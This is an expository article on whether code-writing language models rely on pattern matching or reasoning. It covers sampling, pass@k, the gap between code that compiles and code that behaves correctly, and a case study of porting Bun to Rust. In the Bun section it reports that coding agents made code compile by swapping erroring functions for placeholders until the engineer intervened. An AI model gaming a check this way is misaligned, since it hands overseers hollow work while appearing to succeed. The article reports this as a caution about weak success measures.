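# Pattern Matching and Reasoning in Code-Generating Language Models, and the Effect of Training on Tests

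## How a language model writes a program, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, and these models can now write working programs from descriptions in ordinary language. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, a programming model OpenAI built in 2021, solved 28.8% of the problems in a test set called HumanEval with one attempt at each. GPT-3, a general model from the family Codex was developed from, solved none. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports later success rates above 95% on the same set.

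Researchers accept the scores but disagree about what explains them. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) leave open whether the models rely on an internal model of what code does or on sophisticated pattern matching. The answer depends heavily on how one defines those terms and on what one counts as a correct program.

### One token at a time

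A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, ranging from a single character to a whole word. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This objective, called next-token prediction, does not measure whether a program runs. A model with no further training is called a base model.

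HumanEval contains a function called `incr_list`. The prompt gives its name, a description (return the list with each element raised by 1) and two worked examples, in one of which `[1, 2, 3]` goes in and `[2, 3, 4]` comes out. One line is enough to solve it:

```
return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

A model might produce this as ten tokens: `return`, ` [`, `i`, ` +`, ` 1`, ` for`, ` i`, ` in`, ` l` and `]`. Different models split code differently. Because indentation takes up so much of a Python file, OpenAI added tokens to Codex that stand for runs of spaces, which let it represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

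Suppose the output so far is `return [i`. The model might give ` +` a probability of 0.80, ` for` 0.15 and ` *` 0.05 (these figures are invented). Choosing ` +` leads towards the right answer, ` for` leads to `return [i for i in l]`, which returns an unchanged copy of the list, and ` *` starts a multiplication. All three are ordinary Python, and ` +` is the most probable because of the description in the prompt. The dispute is largely about how the network gets from that description to those probabilities.

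The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the output. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three figures become roughly 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004, and at T = 2 they become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

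Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) write this loop out as an algorithm in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* and point out that it gives no formal guarantee about the result. The loop never executes the program or goes back to remove a token that turned out badly. How often it produces a correct program depends heavily on the problem. A single sample from the largest Codex model had a 0.9 probability of solving `incr_list`. The probability was 0.17 for adding up the odd elements in even positions of a list, and 0.005 for undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

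### What later training and tools add

A base model continues text. Given a request for a function, it may well continue with a second request, because exercise sheets list one request after another. Instruction training trains the model further on requests paired with suitable answers, after which it tends to answer. This can raise scores substantially even on tasks that seem to test only code understanding. Spiess and colleagues asked models to state what short Python programs return, without running them. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 22.08% right as a base model and 47.21% after instruction training. Some of that gain may come from answering in the expected form.

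Developers have since trained some models, called reasoning models, to write intermediate steps before their answers. On the same task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.40%, and a version of it trained on the reasoning texts of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 64.91%. The model produces these steps through the same next-token loop as the rest of its text. But once the text contains "after the second pass, total is 7", later predictions can use that 7 directly. Without the written step, the network would have to work out the total internally each time it was needed.

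The steps vary with the task. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) compares two models of the R1 family and finds that they move from design through implementation to checking when they write code, but simulate the program's values one after another when they predict what code does. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) describes a common sequence of analysing the requirements, clearing up ambiguities, comparing solutions, implementing and reviewing. The most frequent pattern in that study covers only about 17% of the texts, and in some the model goes straight from a plan to the final code with no review. Both papers describe what the texts contain, and a text that appears to include a careful review does not establish that the final program depended on that review.

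The third addition lies outside the network. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents, which let a model run shell commands, edit files and execute tests, and then feed the results back to it as text. Without these tools, the model has to get the program's behaviour right before it finishes writing, using only the program's text. When it has them, a computer runs the program and reports what happened, and the model has to turn a message such as "list index out of range" into a sensible edit. Learned associations between error messages and repairs could help a great deal with that task, but would help much less when the model has no tools.

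In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks in Structured Text, a language for programming industrial controllers. With one attempt per task, 74.63% of the programs behaved correctly. The researchers then had each model produce five candidates, sent any compiler errors back for one repair, and picked a winner by running the candidates on tests that the same model had written beforehand. The rate rose to 83.31% with no change to the models. A score for a system that can run code therefore measures the model and its tools together, and comparing it with a score for a model on its own shows little about what either model has learned.

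### Parsing, compiling and behaving

A program can meet three separate standards. It parses if its text obeys the grammar of the language, with brackets closed and statements in legal positions. It compiles, or type-checks, if the compiler also accepts how the parts fit together, with every name declared and no function given a number where it requires a string. It behaves as specified if it runs and does what the programmer asked.

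Mündler and colleagues illustrate the first two with an unfinished TypeScript function in which the variable `num` holds a number and the text breaks off at `parseInt(num`. Continuing with a semicolon breaks the grammar, and continuing with `ber` produces the undeclared name `number`. CodeLlama 34B, an open model, chose `, 10)`, which reads naturally and parses, but the compiler rejects it because `parseInt` requires a string as its first argument. Continuing with `.toString()` works because it converts the number to a string. Across the models in that study, only about 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript were grammar errors, and the rest were failed type checks.

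Languages differ in how much they check before a program runs. Python checks little beyond grammar, so a Python program needs little more than correct grammar to meet the middle standard. Haskell checks a great deal. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-5 produced code that failed to compile in 4.62% of Java tasks, 13.73% of OCaml tasks and 24.28% of Haskell tasks. The study attributes this to the smaller amount of Haskell and OCaml in the training data, which is plausible, although the strictness of the languages may also contribute.

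The most important distinction for the dispute is between code that compiles and code that behaves correctly. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured both on a TypeScript version of HumanEval with older open models. The small Gemma-2-2B wrote code that compiled 91.8% of the time and was correct 35.7% of the time. For the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B, the figures were 98.1% and 82.3%. The two models therefore differed by about six points on compiling and nearly 47 points on correctness. The small model has most of the ability needed to write TypeScript that compiles, but this is not the same as the ability to write a correct function.

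Newer models have narrowed the gap between compiling and behaving correctly, but have not closed it. In the controller experiment, GPT-5.5's programs compiled in 96.68% of tasks and behaved correctly in 84.39%. Pooled over the eight models, the gap grew from 3.67 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had at most 20 lines to 24.07 points on tasks where it had more than 80.

In one failure from that study, GPT-4o was asked to program a shift register, a row of four bits called Q0 to Q3. On each signal, a new bit D0 enters at Q0 and every old bit moves one place along. GPT-4o wrote the assignments in reading order, starting with `Q0 := D0`. Q0 therefore already held the new bit when the program copied it into Q1, and the new bit was copied into every place in the row. Starting from 1111 with a 0 coming in, the register should have held 0111, but it held 0000. The correct program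 makes the same assignments in reverse order. Both versions compile, and they differ only in this order and therefore in what the variables hold at each step.

Constrained decoding rejects any token that the compiler's rules could not allow at that point. It is meant to make the model write code that compiles, which might also improve the code's behaviour. Mündler and colleagues reported that their version cut compilation errors by more than half and raised the share of correct programs by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms on writing and translating code. Biagiola and colleagues later tested type constraints on the same six models and found that the unconstrained models usually did better on behaviour. Qwen-2.5-32B at low temperature, for example, scored 82.3% without constraints and 72.3% with them. The researchers attribute this to the checker covering only part of TypeScript, so that it sometimes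 blocks valid code and pushes the model into improbable text until it runs out of time. Constraints did help when a grammar checker covered the whole language, most of all for a small model. An outside checker can therefore help, but whether a program compiles is a poor guide to whether it behaves correctly.

The same caution applies to models that can call a compiler. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), compiler access raised the share of Llama 3.3's programs that compiled to 99.9%, with a single failure. The study also measured how similar the programs were to reference solutions, but similarity was not enough to show that they worked correctly.

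### Unit tests and pass@k

A program's behaviour is usually checked with unit tests, short pieces of code that run a function on a given input and compare the result with the expected one. A test for `incr_list` might require that `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` equal `[2, 3, 4]`. HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. It uses tests instead of comparing a program's text with a reference solution because programs with very different text can do the same thing. On the problems its creators examined, right and wrong programs had heavily overlapping scores on a standard measure of textual similarity.

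An incorrect program can pass a test. A function that always returns `[2, 3, 4]` passes the test just given, and the version of `incr_list` that changes nothing passes a test on the empty list. Catching errors depends on what the tests check as well as how many there are. GPT-4o's faulty shift register ended with the right output because a later reset erased the effects of the fault. Checking only the final output would have missed 98 of 157 faulty controller programs.

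Because sampling is random, one attempt per problem gives a noisy score. The common remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, one draws n samples, with n at least k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible handful of k samples and the top counts the handfuls in which all k fail, so the fraction is the chance of drawing nothing but failures. When fewer than k samples failed, the top is zero and the estimate is 1. Averaging over all problems gives the score for the test set.

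If three of ten samples pass, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five samples contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but the Codex researchers warn that it is biased. It uses the observed pass rate of 0.3 in place of the true one, and because (1 − p)ᵏ curves upwards, errors in the observed rate make the score too low on average.

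Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred, but the second figure, called pass@100, assumes that someone has the tests and can use them to pick out a correct program. A refined version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose from a hundred. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. For many problems, then, the samples included a correct program that the model's own probabilities did not identify.

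The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, since a larger batch benefits from variety. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026) applies the same formula to compilation, under the name compile@k, and adds a stricter measure, (c/n)ᵏ, which estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed. If three of ten attempts pass, the stricter measure gives 0.24% at k = 5, while the chance of at least one success is 92%.

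### Pattern matching and reasoning as claims one can test

Pattern matching and reasoning need definitions that let an experiment contradict claims about them. Pattern matching here means producing an answer from learned associations between surface features, without tracking what the program does. Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate states that follow the rules of the problem and change correctly when the rules or the inputs change.

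Pattern matching and reasoning would lead a model to respond differently when a program is edited. Renaming every variable leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so a model that reasons should give the same answer about it, while one that relies on the names may not. Changing a single `+` to `-` barely alters the text but does change the behaviour, so the model's answer should change too. These predictions hold whether or not the model writes out its steps, because a written trace can have no effect on the answer, and a network could in principle keep track of the program's states internally.

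Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching more strictly, for a restricted setting, in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In a program that adds a and b and multiplies the sum by c, for example, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 4) are interchangeable because both sum to 5. A learner given only inputs and outputs can detect that the two pairs gave the same result whenever they appeared with the same c. If its examples also include (2, 3) with c = 8, it can answer for (1, 4) with c = 8 by substitution. Pattern matching, in this sense, means getting answers from the examples through chains of such substitutions, and the learner's coverage is the set of inputs it can reach this way.

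The researchers tested the definition's predictions by training small GPT-2-type networks from scratch on invented two-step functions, with random tables in place of addition and multiplication. Accuracy outside coverage stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long the training ran. The networks learned cases within coverage faster when more shared contexts supported a substitution. Real code is easier to learn than random tables because `+` does the same thing everywhere, and the study lists reuse of an operation as a separate way to generalise beyond coverage. The result therefore shows a limit of one mechanism, but does not show that large models lack others.

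Whether a network is matching patterns or reasoning can also depend on the definition used. When the networks succeeded, they had internally grouped all the pairs that led to the same intermediate value. This is pattern matching by the stricter definition, but by the looser one it begins to look like an intermediate state.

Other researchers define reasoning differently. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that much everyday reasoning, in people as well as models, works by pattern matching, which they don't consider a shallow substitute. They compared 46 models with human volunteers on questions about ordinary events and found similar errors in both when small, seemingly irrelevant details changed. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning as generating intermediate steps along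 with an answer, so any model that writes out steps is reasoning by that definition, even if the steps are wrong. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term more broadly for structured transformations of given information, which researchers usually judge by behaviour. Because of these differences, one paper can describe a result as reasoning while another describes the same result as pattern matching.

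*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. A model's position on it depends on how often the model writes down a "state", a summary complete enough that later steps need nothing earlier. In experiments with a small model on equations and questions about stories, writing states more often made the answers more accurate but also more fragile when something disturbed the text. A spectrum also suits programming, because much competent work lies between copying and calculation. The five levels below are a provisional way to sort evidence, not an established scale.

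| Level | Coding example | A change likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Writing out a textbook quicksort as it stands in many repositories | Asking for descending order |
| Adapting a known template | Turning the usual binary search into a search of orders by date | Asking for the first of several equal dates, which alters the loop's boundaries |
| Combining partial rules of thumb | Adding up odd elements in even positions by joining a habit for "odd", one for "even position" and one for "sum" | Deleting elements during the loop, so that the positions shift |
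| Tracking program state | Assigning the shift register's bits in reverse because `Q0 := D0` destroys the old bit | Altering the rule for what an assignment does |
| Following newly stated rules | Writing the shift register in an invented language where all assignments take effect at once, so that order no longer matters | More new rules, or rules that interact |

A model can work at different levels on different tasks. It may recall quicksort, track state in a four-line loop, and fall back on rules of thumb when the loop has forty lines. One correct program does not show which level the model used, because `return [i + 1 for i in l]` could come from any of the five, including recall if the problem was in the training data.

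A more direct test is to ask models for the intermediate values. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) did this with 400 cases, without letting the models run code. The strongest setting gave the right final output 93.0% of the time on shorter inputs and 77.0% on longer ones, but was right less than 66% of the time on both tasks that asked for the program's state partway through. A model that reached its outputs only by stepping correctly through the program should be able to report the steps, so this gap suggests that the models reached some right answers by a shorter route. The evidence is not conclusive, because a state may contain more values than a final output, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

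## Three views of how code models succeed

Researchers explain the success of code models in three main ways. According to the regularity account, code is so repetitive that learned patterns produce good guesses, and compilers and tests filter out the bad ones. According to the meaning account, a model becomes good at predicting code partly by keeping track of what the code does. According to the mixture account, models succeed by using many partial procedures, each of which works on some problems and fails on others. A researcher can accept parts of more than one account.

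### Regular code and an outside checker

The regularity account starts from a measurement older than large language models. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, proposed that programming languages allow enormous variety but that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive. They tested this with n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it by counting. A 4-gram model estimates the probability that d follows a, b and c as

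p(d | a, b, c) = count(a b c d) / count(a b c followed by anything)

with a correction for sequences missing from the training text. After `for(i=0;i<10`, such a model suggests `;i++){` because that is what usually follows. Nothing in the model represents the value of `i`.

The researchers measured predictability by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in bits:

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

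A model with a cross-entropy of H bits is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2ᴴ equally likely tokens. The researchers stripped the comments from ten Java projects, trained models on 90% of each project's lines, tested them on the other 10%, and averaged the results over ten such splits. On English text, cross-entropy was about 10 bits for a model that counted single words and fell to under 8 bits with longer contexts, equivalent to choosing among a couple of hundred options. On Java, it fell to under 2 bits in some cases, equivalent to fewer than four options. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three tokens of context.

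The low figure might have reflected only Java's grammar, since the language has few keywords and many brackets and semicolons. To check, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was easier to predict from its own code than from any other project's, which grammar alone cannot explain because all ten share it. The models also suggested the right token about half the time when that token was not a Java keyword. Programmers evidently repeat their own names, calls and loop shapes, and a counting model can learn these patterns.

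Low average surprise doesn't mean that a model can write a working program. At 2 bits per token, a model gives one particular 50-token function a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Other functions would also be correct, but there is still much room for error, and the few surprising tokens may be the ones that matter most.

*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) explains why the regularities of code are unusually useful to a learner. A parser can always decide whether a text is legal, a type error points to a particular line, and a sorting function without side effects does the same thing in a web server as in a data pipeline. An image classifier can score well by recognising the background instead of the object, but similar shortcuts work less well in code, because a program with the wrong types fails to compile however natural it looks. Zhao describes training as compressing the structure that human programs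 share, rather than as memorisation, and says that models struggle with unusual cases far from that structure.

Even some questions about a program's behaviour may become predictable this way, such as whether it will eventually stop. No algorithm can answer that question for every possible program, but people write loops of a few conventional kinds. Zhao cites a benchmark of 2,057 programs on which automated tools settled every case and language models reached comparable accuracy, and he credits the regularity of the programs. Someone who holds the meaning account could instead take the result as a sign that the models follow what the loops do.

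Zhao's argument is strongest for parsing and compiling, but a compiler accepts both GPT-4o's faulty shift register and the correct one. Zhao himself ranks testing below compilation as a source of feedback, because tests can show that a program is wrong but never confirm that it is right.

The other half of the regularity account comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that language models generate potential answers that an outside verifier must still check, and that observers who overlook the verifier credit the models with reasoning. He and his colleagues applied this idea in LLM-Modulo, a design in which the model guesses candidate plans and separate critics check them (*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, 2024). *Robust Planning with Compound LLM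 Architectures* (2024) explains that if the critics never approve a wrong plan, the system never outputs one, but it can find a correct plan only if the model proposes it.

These three papers concern planning tasks, such as planning trips and meetings. The argument also applies to programming because compilers and test suites are ready-made critics, although an incomplete test suite can't guarantee that code is correct. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that write code to solve problems. The model proposes a procedure and the surrounding software executes it, since models remain unreliable at carrying out long computations themselves.

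Proposing and checking can solve problems that a model rarely solves in one attempt. Codex had a 0.005 chance of solving the letter-rotation cipher in one attempt, but a thousand independent attempts would include a success with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. Long programs are much harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program requires 200 separate decisions and a model gets each one right nine times in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds less than once in a billion tries. If a checker could examine each decision separately, the model would need only about 222 attempts at single decisions on average. The argument therefore works for large programs only where errors can be located and repaired one at a time, which is the property Zhao emphasises.

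It also requires a checker outside the model, and there may not be one. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) considers the case where nobody has reliable tests. The model then writes both the candidate programs and the tests, and a selection method called CodeT finds groups of candidates that behave alike on those tests. If a right program and a wrong one get the same results, the tests can't help to choose between them. The model must therefore be able to check programs as well as write them. The same was true of the experiment with industrial controllers, where each model wrote its own tests.

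The quality of the proposals also needs explaining. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found it a much better generator than earlier models, and apparently better at using a verifier's feedback. In some domains, a smaller, cheaper model in a loop with a verifier did as well as o1 or better, which favours the regularity account. But an improved grasp of the problem is one possible reason o1's guesses were better than those of earlier models.

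### Prediction that depends on program state

The meaning account turns the training objective to its own advantage. Consider a model that has to continue this text:

```
total = 0
for x in [3, 4, 5]:
    total += x
assert total ==
```

The next token is 12, which appears nowhere in the text. Tests, comments and worked examples contain many such lines, and a model that works out the sum will predict them better than one that has learned only that a number comes next. State also matters in ordinary statements, such as the assignments in the shift register.

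A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure might be. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.1 to nearly 1 saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If one token in a hundred depends on a variable's value like this, a counting model that needs 200 bits to encode those hundred tokens would save less than 2%. A stronger model has already learned most of the easier patterns, so variable values make up a larger share of what it still has to learn. By this reasoning, models should learn local habits first and program state later, if at all.

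In 2023, the linguists Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster argued that producing correct code requires tracking the states of variables, and suggested that code might therefore train this ability better than ordinary prose does. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this suggestion in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, using a task written in English rather than code. The task describes what seven boxes contain, gives up to twelve instructions such as "Remove the car from Box 0" or "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2", and asks for the final contents. They compared base models with versions of the same models further trained on code.

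The researchers sorted their results by how many instructions affected the box, because a model can copy the contents of an untouched box from the description. The original Llama 7B was right 97.93% of the time on untouched boxes and 4.34% of the time on changed ones. Further training on code consistently improved results on changed boxes for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma gained little, and on the harder cases, neither model beat a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned with the box, with or without the further training on code. Further training on mathematics did not consistently improve results. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction training, got 64.9% on changed boxes.

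Because the boxes are described in English, the improvement cannot come from recognising fragments of code, so the study is better evidence for the meaning account than another high coding score would be. However, the researchers compared the code models with versions that had received less training, not with models trained equally long on additional prose. The mathematics comparison only partly fills this gap, because some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code data. A model may also be able to track boxes without using that ability when it writes a program.

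A remark in *interwhen* (2026) points to the same conclusion. *interwhen* reports that a model writing programs in Lean 4, a language that also lets programmers prove properties of their code, had trouble with the syntax but not with the core logic of the problems. Small models writing TypeScript had the opposite weakness, producing code that usually compiled but often behaved incorrectly. If the observation about Lean is right, the model had some grasp of the solution that did not depend on fluency in the language. But the observation is an impression from the researchers' own reading, and the compiler check they used cannot confirm that the logic was sound.

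Supporters of the meaning account can also point to the number of possible programs. With only 20 possible operations at each step, there are about 10¹³ different ten-step programs and about 10²⁶ twenty-step ones. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so a model that solves arbitrary problems of this length cannot have seen most of the answers. This rules out looking up whole programs, but the model could still be assembling new ones from familiar pieces. Both Zhao's compressed structure and the substitutions that Chang and colleagues studied go beyond stored examples. Other researchers ask whether a learner given only Java source could ever discover what the code does, and whether probes can find program states inside trained networks.

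### Procedures of uneven reach

The mixture account draws support from a study of where models' answers come from in the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked which training documents had made the models' answers more or less probable. In principle one could find out by removing a document, training the model again and comparing the results, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result instead:

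influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The last term, ∇L(x, θ), gives the direction in which document x pushes the weights during training. H describes how the overall training loss curves around those weights, and its inverse converts the push into an estimated change in them. The first term measures how sensitive the answer's probability is to such a change. A score of 1 means the document raised the log probability of the answer by about 1. To check the method, the researchers deleted high-scoring documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell further than when they deleted documents at random.

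They scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and simple linear equations. The researchers chose problem types that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The answers were not simply absent from the sample, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found documents in it that contained steps of the solution but had not ranked among the most influential.

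The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included one that gave the method in code or mathematics for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. The researchers found this correlation in three of the four combinations of model and task, and mostly did not find it for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They attribute some of the correlation to shared formatting.

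Documents that were influential for one type of reasoning, such as slopes, were generally not influential for another, such as linear equations, as one would expect if the models had learned a collection of procedures rather than a single general method. Code was also heavily overrepresented among the influential documents, though this was true both of those that raised the probability of an answer and of those that lowered it.

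Ruis and colleagues looked at only a small sample of the training data, so the models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. In that case, the results would reveal little about how the models reason. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the effects of instruction training, and in their estimates they treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Most importantly, they studied mathematics and did not test whether models write programs in the same way, though that is a reasonable inference.

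Two later papers give more direct evidence of cause by changing the training data. Both use procedural data, which are sequences generated by a simple algorithm. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular algorithmic abilities, and locates useful structures inside the trained networks. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with such data improves later training on language, code and mathematics. The first result is consistent with models learning a collection of specialised procedures. The second suggests that some of these procedures are general enough to help with material that looks quite different.

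If models' procedures cover some problems very well and others hardly at all, that would also explain why the wider debate keeps reversing. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions, and how such models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Writing out steps would extend the range of problems a model can solve, because the model can then repeat a procedure that is reliable for one step. This could explain why a Llama model got better at predicting program outputs after training on another model's reasoning.

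### The Bun port

The accounts are easier to compare on a single case. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that the move would have taken three engineers about a year. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once. The work cost around $165,000.

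Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found some independent evidence that the new version went into use. When he inspected his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, he found the version number of a Bun release that had not yet come out. His check doesn't show that the Rust program behaves exactly like the Zig one.

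Sumner first talked with the model for about three hours to produce a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. In another workflow, agents traced through the code to decide how long each piece of data should stay in memory. One copy of the model then translated each file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied corrections. When they finished, none of the code worked, and after the agents resolved circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided up and fixed.

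The next step was to run Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on either version. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests making nearly 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that his team did not delete or skip any of them. Over two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Willison calls the suite a "crucial enabling factor" because it defined what any correct version had to do.

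The regularity account explains much of this. The Zig source already contained every design decision, the guide supplied the patterns, and the compiler and tests located errors one at a time, as the calculation with 200 decisions requires. The account also fits the mistakes. Sumner knows of 19 regressions, cases where the new version broke something that used to work, and says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one, the Zig program called a function inside an `assert`, whose contents Zig evaluates in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with everything inside it, so the function stopped running in those builds. A translator guided by appearances would make this mistake, but a tired engineer might make it too.

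Filtering alone cannot explain the result. The model produced about 690 million tokens of output, or roughly 680 for each line added in the final change, including reviews, abandoned drafts and planning. Each line can have had only a few dozen tries, so the proposals must have been good before filtering. Some of them also required facts that neither the source text nor the compiler supplied directly. In one case, the translated code called a library to close a connection and then immediately released the memory that described it. The code compiled, but the library finishes closing the connection only later, and would then have used that memory and released it a second time. A reviewing copy of the model, which was given only the change itself, identified the problem and explained the order of events. Those who favour the meaning account can cite this as evidence that the model tracks what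 a program does over time. But memory errors of this type are common and well documented, so the model may instead have recognised a familiar error.

On the mixture account, the port relied on many procedures, and their limits show in the results. Replacing `assert` with its nearest Rust equivalent, for example, works almost everywhere but fails when the assertion contains a call with a side effect. The separate review applied another procedure to the same code, so it could catch errors that translation had missed. The mixture account fits these facts well, but it would also have fit many other outcomes.

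The tests could not produce the first draft, and they did not catch the 19 regressions. But they gave the agents a measure of success that did not depend on the model's own judgement. Telling the agents to make the code compile was a poor substitute. At one stage they did it by replacing functions that had errors with placeholders, until Sumner changed the instructions. He watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and adjusted them when they went wrong, which raises Kambhampati's question of who is steering when a person who can recognise wrong answers stays involved. Sumner reports no attempt without the tests or without his supervision, so the port shows what the model, the tools and an expert can do together, but not how much each contributed.

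### Where the accounts differ on the facts

None of the three views requires models to look up whole programs, and under all three, compilers and tests raise success rates. Their predictions differ on the points below, which experiments can test.

| Question of fact | Regularity account | Meaning account | Mixture account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do networks hold the values of variables and use them? | They have little need to; any trace should barely affect the output | Yes, and disturbing those values should change the output | For some operations and some lengths of program |
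| Does accuracy survive an edit that changes names but not behaviour? | It drops as familiar cues disappear | It mostly survives | It survives for well-practised operations |
| Can models program in an unfamiliar language from its stated rules? | Only near known patterns, or with many tries and a good checker | Yes, once the rules are clear | Where the new rules resemble procedures already learned |
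| How much success remains without a compiler or tests? | Little on long programs | Most of it | It varies, and written steps help |
| What does training on test results change? | Good candidates become more frequent | Models can get better at working through programs | Some procedures improve and others do not |

Uneven answers would favour the mixture account only if its supporters had predicted the pattern, because "many partial procedures" could explain almost any uneven results. Ruis and colleagues suggest a way to test the account. If procedures come from documents that demonstrate them, a model should succeed, even with new numbers and names, where its training data contain many demonstrations of the required procedure, and fail where the data contain few.

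## Whether program text alone can teach what programs do

The meaning account assumes that a model can learn what programs do by reading them. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of program text alone can teach this. Other researchers have since replied with proofs about what a learner could infer in principle and experiments on what trained networks represent internally.

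### Java without inputs or outputs

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of a language, such as marks on a page or characters in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside the language. For a Java program, this is the function from inputs to outputs that a computer carries out when it runs the program. They write the relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is a program's text and i is the function it computes. A system that has learned what Java means can work out i from e, so it can execute programs.

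Suppose someone trains a language model of any type, for as long as they like, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The training data contain only source code, with no compiler, no compiled programs, and no sample inputs or outputs. The person then shows the model a program and asks for its output.

Bender and Koller admit that this test is ridiculous and seems patently unfair, but they say the unfairness is the point. To execute a program, a model must connect the program's text to something the training data leave out. The data contain only the text, so nothing in them distinguishes the right connection from the wrong ones. More source code doesn't help, because it only adds more text.

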